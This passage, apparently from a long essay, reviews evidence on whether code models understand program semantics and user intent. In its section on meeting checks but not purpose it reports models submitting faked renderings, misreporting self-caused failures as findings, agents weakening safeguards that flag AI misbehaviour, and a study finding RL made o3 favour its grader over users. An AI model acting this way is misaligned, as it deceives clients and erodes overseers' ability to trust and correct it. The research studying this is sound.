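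Knowing common practice helps more when the task is to build something conventional. In February 2026, Anthropic released a C compiler that a team of Claude agents had written. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can carry out. This one had about 100,000 lines of Rust and could compile the Linux kernel. Skeptics replied that several C compilers are open source and that textbooks explain how to write one, so Claude had probably seen everything it needed. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM, reviewed the code and found that it combined known techniques well.

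The best-known open-source C compilers are written in C and C++, so Claude could not have copied them line by line into Rust. The parts of a compiler must also fit together in great detail for large programs such as Linux to build. But C has a published standard, extensive tests and existing compilers to compare results with, which gives agents an unusually clear target. Claude's compiler is strong evidence that models can combine known techniques on a large scale, but it could have succeeded without any new ideas about compilers.

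### A problem with no published solution

An open problem is a better test of whether a model can find a new idea. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, November 2026) solved one that had been open for decades.

Suppose the weather project wants to connect all its stations by cable and knows the price of every possible link. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that joins them all. Many algorithms can find it, and the open question was how fast an algorithm could do so. An algorithm takes linear time if its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, so a network twice as large takes about twice as long.

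Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers already had a linear-time algorithm that made random choices. The best one without randomness was slower by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. The new algorithm removes this factor. This matters little in practice, but specialists had long tried to do it, and Aaronson's wife Dana, also a computer scientist, had spent about two years on the problem.

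Khanna, Putterman and Song credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the work themselves, then simplified and clarified it.

*Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026) helps show which part of the solution was new. Pettie and Ramachandran had already shown how to get a linear-time algorithm from a proof that the number of price comparisons need only grow in proportion to the number of links. Khanna, Putterman and Song supplied the first such proof. The solution therefore combines a new argument with a known result, as a human mathematician's solution usually would.

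The first explicit limit after the new proof was 944 comparisons per link. Zadeh lowered it to less than 5.824, partly by adapting a method from the new paper, and proved that some networks require more than 1.641 comparisons per link.

Recall cannot explain this result, because no solution had been published. Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) describes another result from the same week, OpenAI's proof about the fastest possible way to multiply two square tables of numbers. For tables with n rows, the number of steps grows roughly as n raised to some power, and researchers had looked for the lowest possible power since the late 1960s. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that it was 2. OpenAI's AI proved that it is exactly 9/4, so a model that only repeated expert opinion would have tried to prove something false.

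Current systems can therefore find solutions that were not in their training data. We can't infer from these successes how often they can do so, because people are more likely to publish a solved problem than a failed attempt. The problems were also stated exactly, so a model could solve them without guessing at unstated requirements. Issues in someone else's project are rarely stated that exactly, so a system that can solve the first kind of problem may still be unreliable at fixing such issues.

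The spanning-tree algorithm is also poor evidence of what training on public code alone can produce. GPT-6.2 Astra is a general model that learned from far more than repositories and had extensive further training. It ran at its highest effort settings, so the result is partly due to the computation it spent on the problem. A model trained only on GitHub would have seen plenty of programs that find spanning trees, but few of the proofs that explain why one method is faster than another.

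## Does performance survive changes to the program?

A programmer can rewrite a function without changing what it does, and a system that follows execution semantics should then predict the same outputs as before. It should also notice a small edit that does change the behavior. Suppose a library charges 5 dollars for a book that is more than a week late:

```python
def late_fee(days):
    if days > 7:
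        return 5
    else:
        return 0
```

The next version renames the variable, swaps the branches and negates the condition:

```python
def late_fee(q):
    if q <= 7:
        return 0
    else:
        return 5
```

Both versions charge nothing for 7 days and 5 dollars for 8. If someone changes `<=` to `<` in the second version, a book 7 days late costs 5 dollars. The fee for any other number of days stays the same.

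A good test includes both changes that preserve the program's meaning and changes that alter it. A model that remembered the first version and ignored later edits would look stable when the meaning stayed the same, and only the 7-day case would reveal the problem. A model could also be stable while getting every version wrong.

### Swapped names and a language that counts from 1

Ahmed and colleagues swapped two branches and had models fill in the comparison. In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) instead negated a condition in a known solution, cut the program off just before the first branch, and had ten models write the branches. One program compared two neighboring numbers in a triangle and added the larger to a total. When the test changed from `>` to `<=`, the model StarCoder still wrote the branches in their original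 order, so the program added the smaller number.

The team also reordered independent statements and renamed variables. It scored each task by

ME = |A(changed) − A(original)|

where A is 1 if the completed program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The average of ME is the share of tasks on which the change flipped the result. Some changes led to incorrect code on more than 20% of the tasks. The measure counts flips in both directions, though, and a model that picks its tokens partly at random would flip some results even if nothing had changed.

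Two studies from 2023 changed the rules of Python instead. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez et al., 2023) put lines such as `len, print = print, len` before 1,000 functions from GitHub. After that line, `print(x)` returns the length of x and `len(x)` prints it. The study compared the probability each model gave to the original code, which was now wrong, with the probability it gave to a corrected version. Every model gave the wrong code a higher probability every time, and in two families of models the gap tended to be wider for larger models.

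That is weaker evidence than it looks, because code on GitHub rarely swaps `len` and `print` on purpose, so the wrong code was the more likely text. But the researchers also asked chat models which of the two programs was correct. Anthropic's models chose the correct one 10% to 18% of the time and OpenAI's less than 4%. Random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so the models favored the more common code even when the task was to find the correct code.

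In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that it counts list items from 1 instead of 0. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 predicted 73.5% of program outputs correctly for Python and 24.8% for ThonPy. On programming problems where the difference mattered, its first-attempt success rate (pass@1) fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. GPT-4 had understood the new rule, since it got 90.9% of very simple ThonPy programs right, but it could not apply the rule reliably in longer ones.

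### Recent models under new rules

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on more recent open models. Each model received a program in a small C-like language, with the language's grammar and formal rules. The model had to predict whether the program would run and, if not, identify the rule it broke.

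One condition swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` subtracted and `*` divided. This made `5 * 0` a division by zero and `5 / 0` a valid multiplication. The condition resembles the imagined world in which Java's `+` subtracts, except that these models had the rules in writing. Another condition used unfamiliar symbols. The three strongest models got the following scores on programs adapted from human-written code.

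| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Ministral 3 14B, with reasoning | 99% | 79% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with reasoning | 99% | 81% | 72% |

DeepSeek-Qwen lost one point with new symbols and 22 with swapped ones. It could apply unfamiliar rules but had trouble when the rules contradicted what it had learned about familiar symbols. Most of the weaker models did worse with new symbols than with swapped ones, so they may have had difficulty following the written rules at all. Scores in the table fell by up to 10 points when the researchers wrote the rules in a different notation.

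The task also got harder as programs got longer. On randomly generated programs with a median of 786 lines, DeepSeek-Qwen scored 89% when symbols had their usual meanings and 58% when the meanings were swapped. Some of the models' mistakes were minor, such as describing the error correctly but citing the number of a neighboring rule. These models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

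### Predicting outputs after a change

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested 14 models on CruxEval's short functions, which are written in ordinary Python. Eleven were open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The others were OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers first changed only the inputs. For each of 684 functions, they altered the original input to make ten new ones, ran the function on each, and had the models predict the outputs. They also rewrote the functions by swapping operands or blocks of code, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and inserting code that had no effect. In a separate test, they replaced the variable names with names that were common in other Python projects but unrelated to the function.

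Average accuracy can hide a model's failure to follow a particular program, so Spiess and colleagues also measured the share of programs for which a model got all ten new inputs right.

| Model | Original | New inputs | All ten new inputs right | Rewritten code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.4% | 33.8% | 11.8% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 64.9% | 62.9% | 29.7% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
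| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 33.5% | 57.9% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |

The last two columns come from a slightly larger set of functions, on which these models' original scores were up to 1.5 points higher.

Gemini's results are close to what one would expect from a system that follows short programs. GPT-5.2 matched Gemini's score on the original functions but lost about 20 points or more after every kind of change. The open models' averages changed less, but that means little for a model like Llama, which was already wrong on most of the original functions.

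GPT-5.2's mistakes were concentrated in some of the programs. If it had an independent 79.6% chance of being right on each input, it would get all ten right for only about 10% of programs. It got all ten right for 56.1%, and slightly more than half of the inputs right on the remaining programs. It therefore seems to have followed some functions reliably and others poorly.

Another result casts doubt on the 99.1%. When Spiess and colleagues kept the original functions and inputs but added instructions to track types and exceptions, GPT-5.2's score fell to 76.2%, about the same as after the changes to the code. Only about 4% of the answers changed from a correct value to a mistaken prediction of an exception, which explains little of the drop. GPT-5.2 may have seen the benchmark in its published form. The commercial models also ran on default settings, which may have allowed them very different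 amounts of reasoning.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more when a function crashed. The original prompt required models to complete an assertion such as `assert mean([]) == ??` with a value, even though the correct prediction is an error. On inputs that raised exceptions, GPT-5.2 named the right exception 14.8% of the time and Gemini 48.6%. Adding an instruction and an example about exceptions raised the scores to 80.6% and 98.2%. Most of the earlier failures therefore came from following the instruction to give a value, and did not show that the models were unable to predict the crash.

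Spiess and colleagues also counted the decisions a program made as it ran, such as whether to repeat a loop or which branch to take. Average accuracy across the 14 models was 58.5% for runs with at most one decision and 33.7% for runs with more than 27. Gemini was the only model whose accuracy did not tend to fall as the number of decisions rose.

A model could keep giving the old answer after a change that alters a program's behavior, so these changes need a different test. *SCRBench* (2026) applies one to five edits to short Python programs, and some of these edits change what the program does. Five models had to judge whether the two versions were equivalent, diagnose the change in behavior, and reconstruct the sequence of edits. The best scores were 99.69% on equivalence and 97.07% on diagnosis, but Llama 3.1 8B scored only 22.67% on diagnosis. Even models that did well on both tasks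 were much less accurate at reconstructing the edits. Reconstruction partly tests a separate skill, since a programmer who understood both versions perfectly might still struggle to recover five edits in order.

### Being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar standard of consistency outside programming, to general questions that most people find easy. Its 544 questions, more than half of which include an image, form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times without tools.

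If a model gives c correct answers out of six, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

The score for a family is the product of this number over its four questions, which is the chance that all 16 draws are correct. If a model gets one of its 24 answers to a family wrong, its ordinary accuracy is 96%, but its family score is only C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15 = 1/3.

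The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single tries correctly, and their family scores averaged 85.8%. If their mistakes had been independent, the family scores would have averaged only about 60%. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it got right on only some tries.

Most wrong answers were errors in reading an image. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the mathematical and algorithmic families, which are the closest to following a program. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model overlooked the changed detail and either solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise. This is the same kind of mistake as using `len` for length after a line of code has swapped it with `print`.

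Four people also answered each original question, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and were right 90.8% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. To make the test hard for models, they also kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Nobody answered the same question repeatedly, so there is no human score to compare with the 85.8%. In the larger set before this selection, people were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions, the category on which models were most accurate in the final test.

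### Scratch paper and interpreters

People also make more mistakes with unfamiliar rules, and a programmer would probably need to read ThonPy slowly. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people might do worse under time pressure but could adapt given enough time to reason and revise. They did not test people on ThonPy programs.

The closest direct comparison uses letters instead of code. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) describes a test in which people and GPT-4 completed patterns in a shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 did worse than people on its own, but about as well as they did when it could run code. It wrote the code itself and used it only to look up each letter's position, so it still had to find the pattern without help. Its failures without code seem to have come largely from counting errors.

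Language models can use written reasoning to keep track of intermediate steps. DeepSeek R1 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further training in reasoning, got all ten new inputs right for 29.7% of the CruxEval functions, compared with Llama's 11.8%. On Humanity's First Exam, reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its score on mathematical and algorithmic families from 97.5% to 55.1%. In 2023, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt helped GPT-4 much less with ThonPy, raising its score from 18.6% to 24.8%.

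A model that finds the output of `late_fee(7)` by reasoning is still working out what the program does, whereas one that calls an interpreter is not. Tests of what a model has learned about execution semantics should therefore exclude tools, as Bender and Koller's Java test did. It makes more sense to allow tools in tests of practical programming, since an agent must still decide what to run and interpret the results.

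*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 54 real issues and let them run code. The researchers rewrote each repository in several ways without changing its behavior. Besides routine rewrites, some versions contained useless code with words from the issue, which could mislead an agent searching for the right file. The researchers combined four models with two agent programs, and ran each combination 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. The repeated runs let them separate the effect of the rewriting from ordinary variation between attempts.

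The share of issues solved fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 comparisons. Three issues accounted for about two thirds of the largest drop. The agents often needed more steps to get the same result, and costs rose by up to 23%. These figures are averages over random rewrites, so rewrites chosen to confuse the agents could lower performance further. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the rewrites made well-known projects less familiar to the agents.

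The sessions show that running code and inspecting a project's history can help an agent, but they don't always. One agent looked at the commit history, saw that the latest commit had added the odd code, and restored the earlier version before making its fix. In another session, the agent's own edit caused a test to fail, but the agent blamed a piece of text that the researchers had split in two and submitted the faulty edit unchanged.

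## Does success at real software work show a grasp of intent?

Running `late_fee(7)` shows that it returns 0, but not whether the library wants to charge for a book seven days late. A librarian who asks for "a 5-dollar charge on books more than a week late" may not mention that the library closes for two weeks in August, or that children pay nothing. Professional programmers often get requests like this, so their work is an obvious place to look for evidence that models grasp task intent.

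### Three standards for finished work

Suppose someone requests a weekly average for each station in the weather project. An agent copies the body of `mean` into a new file and adds a rule that returns zero for an empty list. The only test for the new feature uses a list of seven temperatures, and the agent's code passes.

The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, might still reject the code because they know that an offline station must not report zero degrees and they don't want two copies of the same function. If they are busy and merge it anyway, the harm may not appear for months. Someone who doesn't know about the copy might then change `mean` to ignore readings from a faulty sensor, and the hourly and weekly figures would stop agreeing.

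Passing the test shows that the code behaves correctly for one input, and the test covers only the part of the intent that its author thought to include. Maintainers can judge whether the code fits the rest of the intent and some of the design rationale, even if nobody wrote them down. The project's long-term soundness depends mostly on the rationale, and nobody can measure that soundness when the agent finishes.

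A maintainer's verdict is still an imperfect measure of understanding. Maintainers turn down good code because they don't want the feature or would have written it differently, and they sometimes miss faults in bad code. A fair study would hide who wrote each patch from the maintainers and include patches by people to show how often maintainers reject those too.

Agents now draft a large share of the changes on GitHub, which shows that programmers find agents useful, but maintainers may reject or rewrite those drafts. Goedecke estimates that about 10% of what agents produce ends up in a proposed change. This is closer to the right kind of evidence, though it comes from one engineer.

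### Requests from OpenAI's researchers

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These estimates come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Success also varied with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

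Researchers made these requests in the course of their work. They specified in advance only what they chose to write, and the agent had to work out the rest, so the figures come closer to measuring a grasp of task intent than a SWE-bench score does.

However, another AI system may have judged whether the work succeeded. For an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI used an agent to classify each task as a success or failure and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Vague requests are probably among the hardest to classify, so this method may discard some of the best tests of intent. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

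OpenAI's September report also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. A researcher may use a correction halfway through to add something the original request left out, in which case the agent succeeds without having grasped at the start what the researcher wanted. The unaided rates in the November report avoid this problem.

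Researchers may also have changed what they delegate. People who have learned which requests an agent misreads will phrase those requests more clearly or do the work themselves. Some of the increase from 23% to 46% may therefore come from researchers understanding agents better.

The gap between 79% and 25% could also reflect the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's grasp of intent. Problems in a training run often show up in the measurements, while code that runs models for users has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system. An agent could know exactly what the researcher wants and still fail to write that code.

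Some of OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained in interviews about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. People can evidently value an agent highly while distrusting its judgment. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote between January and August, which indicates that the researchers kept most of it for themselves.

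Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. The Rundown AI explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Broad prompts specify less, so they are a better test of whether a system grasps intent, but Anthropic's estimate relies partly on ratings by Claude.

### Would a client accept the work?

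The Remote Labor Index uses human judges. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, an agent receives the client's brief and files. Reviewers then compare its work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

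In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The index mainly tests whether a system grasps intent, because a brief never lists everything a client expects. The reviewers are not the original clients, so they can judge expectations that most clients share, such as a video that plays properly, better than one client's particular wishes. The index's 23 fields extend well beyond software such as web applications and data analysis to architecture, animation and audio production. A system that fails to deliver a usable 3D model may have understood the brief but lacked the skill to carry it out.

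For the July evaluation, the researchers added a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against each item in the brief, and sent them back for changes until it approved them or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety credits this loop with turning extra spending into better work. If the critic and the worker use the same model, that model must have been able to spot some requirements it had failed to act on the first time. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more.

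The researchers also tried replacing the human reviewers with AI reviewers calibrated on older models. The AI reviewers ranked the models roughly correctly, but they gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that the human reviewers did, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for their own research. The error there may be much smaller, though, because it is presumably easier to judge whether a training script works than whether a building design would satisfy a client.

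### An employer's standard

The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

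The following month, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Again no model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so those benchmarks didn't reflect a large difference in how well the models did Epoch's work.

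In the October tests, models generally did better at clearly defined work, including coding, than at tasks that involved judgment or picking up patterns from examples. For instance, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model still crammed too much information into its chart, while an Epoch designer with the same task made a clean, simple one. People often use examples to convey requirements they find hard to put into words, but the examples were not enough for the model in this case.

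*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) reports a better result from a much looser request. When Fable 5.2 came out, Mollick, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked it for "the most impressive thing I can share with people." With no further guidance, it made a video with a twist ending, which he considered the work of a human expert.

Mollick's request left more unsaid than Epoch's, but that may have made it easier to satisfy. Many different videos could have impressed his readers, while relatively few charts would have suited Epoch. A vague request is therefore a good test of intent only if the person judging the work cares enough about the missing details to notice a wrong guess.

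### What a machine-checked proof establishes

For some claims about software, a computer can be the judge. Someone first states a property of the code in a formal language, then someone writes a proof that the code has it, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step. A test of `late_fee` tries a few numbers of days, but a proof can establish that, for every whole number d,

late_fee(d) = 0 if d ≤ 7, and 5 if d > 7

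Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after patching bugs it had found. For example, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

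Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose lack the protection of a proof checker. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts by an internal model in October after finding that a sign error undermined an argument and work that depended on it. A checker would have rejected the faulty step.

The proofs for the 123 libraries are strong evidence about execution semantics. A model may try many arguments before the checker accepts one, but the accepted proof holds for every input the property covers, including inputs nobody has tried. The proof does not show that anyone wanted the code to have that property.

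For example, somebody in the weather project might specify that `mean` must return a number for every list of temperatures, including an empty one. The original function fails this requirement, but the newcomer's version meets it by returning zero for an empty list. A model could prove that the newcomer's version satisfies the specification, even though it would report an average of zero degrees for every offline station, whatever the actual temperature.

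Freedom from memory errors is a safer choice because almost everyone wants it, whatever the software is for. A model can prove it for a program while knowing little about what the program's users need. By contrast, no one could write the full specification for `late_fee` until the librarian mentioned the August closure.

### Meeting the checks but not the purpose

Models sometimes produce work that only appears to do what the person asked. In one 3D modeling project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted faked renderings, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

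GPT-6 Astra made a different kind of mistake in the experiment that Hong and colleagues describe. While running a pilot study of other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although the token limit had caused them.

GPT-6 Astra seems to have misunderstood what its results showed. Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for the renderings, because a model that fakes a picture of the finished object presumably has some idea of what the client hoped to see. It may have been unable to build the object and instead produced something that would pass a quick check.

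In other cases, the outcome fits either explanation. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. The agents could have mistaken the safeguards for faulty code, much as the newcomer mistook the crash in `mean` for a bug, or they could have recognized the safeguards' purpose and put finishing the task first.

Højmark and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate these explanations in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI:

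1. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training.
2. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another.
3. They measured which side each version favored.

Versions of the model from later in the run sided more with the grader. The researchers had taught every version what its users or developers wanted, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the change. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model more likely to follow the preferences of whoever was scoring it.

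A model can therefore represent what people want and still act on something else. The study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work, where a model has to infer both what the user wants and how someone will check the result. It covers only one training run, and developers normally add safety training, which might weaken the effect.

The result makes everyday examples harder for both critics and optimists to use as evidence. A model that tampered with tests may still have understood the request, since deleting a test is sometimes a good way to get a reward. And a model that satisfied a client may only have been pursuing high scores, which leads to the same behavior as pursuing what the client wants if the checks happen to match the client's wishes.

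A partial remedy is to show the finished work to the same model in a fresh session and ask it to explain whether the client would be happy. If the model points out the faked rendering, it has at least some of the relevant knowledge. If it doesn't, it may lack that knowledge, or it may still be giving the response it expects to score well. Changing what the model expects the grader to reward, as Højmark and colleagues did, is more informative but takes far more work.

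Developers also treat understanding users' intent and restraining a model's behavior as separate problems. OpenAI describes significant progress on both in its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*. A model could improve a great deal at one without improving at the other.

### What the successes say about public code

Even a model that clearly grasps intent may not have learned to do so from repositories. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of research and major investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (work on making a model act as people intend). Developers also train the leading models on vast amounts of prose and on people's judgments of their responses.

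A model could learn about intent from ordinary prose, human ratings and reinforcement learning. In ordinary prose, people often explain what they want and complain when they don't get it. When people rate a model's responses, they show fairly directly which readings of a request they prefer. Reinforcement learning on past GitHub issues starts from public material, but the feedback on the model's own attempts is new information.

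The software around the model matters too. An agent that checks its work against the brief may satisfy a client even if its model missed several requirements on the first attempt. The 41.3% therefore measures the complete system, and one can't separate out the part that came from public code.

In a direct experiment, researchers would train several models of the same size, one on repositories alone and the others on repositories plus prose, human feedback or reinforcement learning. They would give all the models the same tools and the same set of real requests with important details missing. People who knew what the requesters wanted would judge the results without knowing which model had produced them. A model trained only on repositories might follow instructions poorly, so the researchers would also need a way to separate its knowledge of intent from its ability to hold a conversation.

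Without such an experiment, failures are somewhat more informative about the narrow question than successes. If a model trained on public code and much else still misses what people want, public code alone was probably not enough to teach it. Even this inference is uncertain, because Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can draw a model away from what its users want.

The successes count against Chollet's prediction, but they are less relevant to Naur's argument that a program's theory stays with the people who built it. OpenAI's work with agents, the freelance projects and Epoch's tasks all tested whether a system could complete a piece of work. To test Naur's claim, researchers would have to let agents maintain a large project for years, guided only by its written records, and see whether they could keep changing it without destroying its design.

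## Is "genuine" understanding more than reliable performance?

Suppose a future code model predicts every program's output correctly, asks the librarian about the August closure before writing `late_fee`, and leaves the crash in `mean` alone because it has identified the crash's purpose. Some people would say this model understands programming, while others would say it only behaves as if it does. Another test would not change the second group's minds, because they mean something different by "understands".

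*Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (Moore, 2022) sorts the main views by whether they see understanding as reliable responses, the right internal representations, or a mapping between words and their meanings. Other researchers treat understanding as a matter of degree.

### Reliable performance

On the simplest account, a system understands programs if it does well on an open-ended range of tasks, including ones nobody planned for. Python's interpreter runs programs almost perfectly, but few people would say it understands them, since it can't do other tasks, such as explaining a function like `mean` or adapting it to a new request.

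The evidence that a code model understands programming is then its record on unfamiliar programs, rewritten code and vague requests. Gemini 3 Pro's consistent results on CruxEval suggest that it understands short functions, while GPT-4's trouble with a version of Python that indexes from 1 was evidence against its understanding. No finite set of results can settle the question, but employers also judge programmers on limited evidence, and no programmer could meet a standard of perfection.

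The account of understanding as reliable performance is the easiest to test because it doesn't depend on how a system gets its answers. Moore points out that, in the most extreme form of this account, an enormous table with a sensible reply to every possible sequence of inputs would count as a system that understands.

### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used such a table to argue that behavior isn't enough. He imagined a team listing every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side always replies sensibly. The list would be vast but finite. When someone types a sentence, a simple machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each further sentence from the person, the machine searches again for conversations that begin with the whole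 exchange so far. Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would converse as sensibly as the people who wrote the list.

Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant games are not evidence that he is good at chess. Similarly, when Gemini 3 Flash recited a fix to Django from memory, the fix reflected the skill of the programmer who wrote it.

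Block accepts that his machine may be impossible to build. He roughly estimates that it would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. But he is disputing a claim about what "intelligence" means, so the machine only has to be logically possible. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

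A real model can't store an answer for every possible input. There are 2³²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, possible lists of five 64-bit whole numbers, so a model that could average randomly chosen ones would have to calculate the averages rather than look them up. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't give 13 × 12. But a model might store the common answers and use rules of thumb for the rest, and an ordinary test might not reveal this.

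On the second account, then, understanding also requires the right internal organization. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose three tiers of it:

- **Concepts.** The model has one internal feature for the different appearances of the same thing. A code model might have a feature for empty lists that responds to `[]`, `len(xs) == 0` and `not xs`.
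- **The state of the world.** The model connects features into facts and keeps them up to date, for example by tracking that `t` is now 6.
- **Principles.** The model replaces many separate facts with one compact mechanism, such as a general rule for division by zero.

One of their examples of a concept is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers amplified the feature, the model said it was the bridge, so the feature was affecting what the model wrote. For principles, they cite "grokking", in which a network memorizes examples for a long time and then suddenly starts to solve new ones, usually becoming simpler inside as it does so.

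Probes and interventions provide the relevant evidence. If researchers found that a model got its answers from stored examples, that would count against understanding even if every answer was right. Beckmann and Queloz find that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with crude shortcuts, so the verdict may also differ between tasks. For instance, the small network that learned to follow variable assignments kept its old shortcut for answers on the first line.

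It is harder to say which internal organization is good enough. Block does not require a system to work like a human brain and says it would be chauvinism to deny Martians intelligence because they processed information differently. But he admits he can't say much about the "richness" that his machine lacks. Moore thinks reliable behavior is necessary for understanding and a similar enough internal representation is sufficient, which leaves open how similar the representation has to be.

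### A link to something outside the text

On the third account, understanding requires a connection to the world or to what speakers intend. In Searle's Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for answering Chinese messages. People outside think a Chinese speaker wrote the replies, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle thinks a computer running a program is in the same position. He assumes perfect replies from the start, so he wouldn't count any test result as evidence of understanding, even from a better program.

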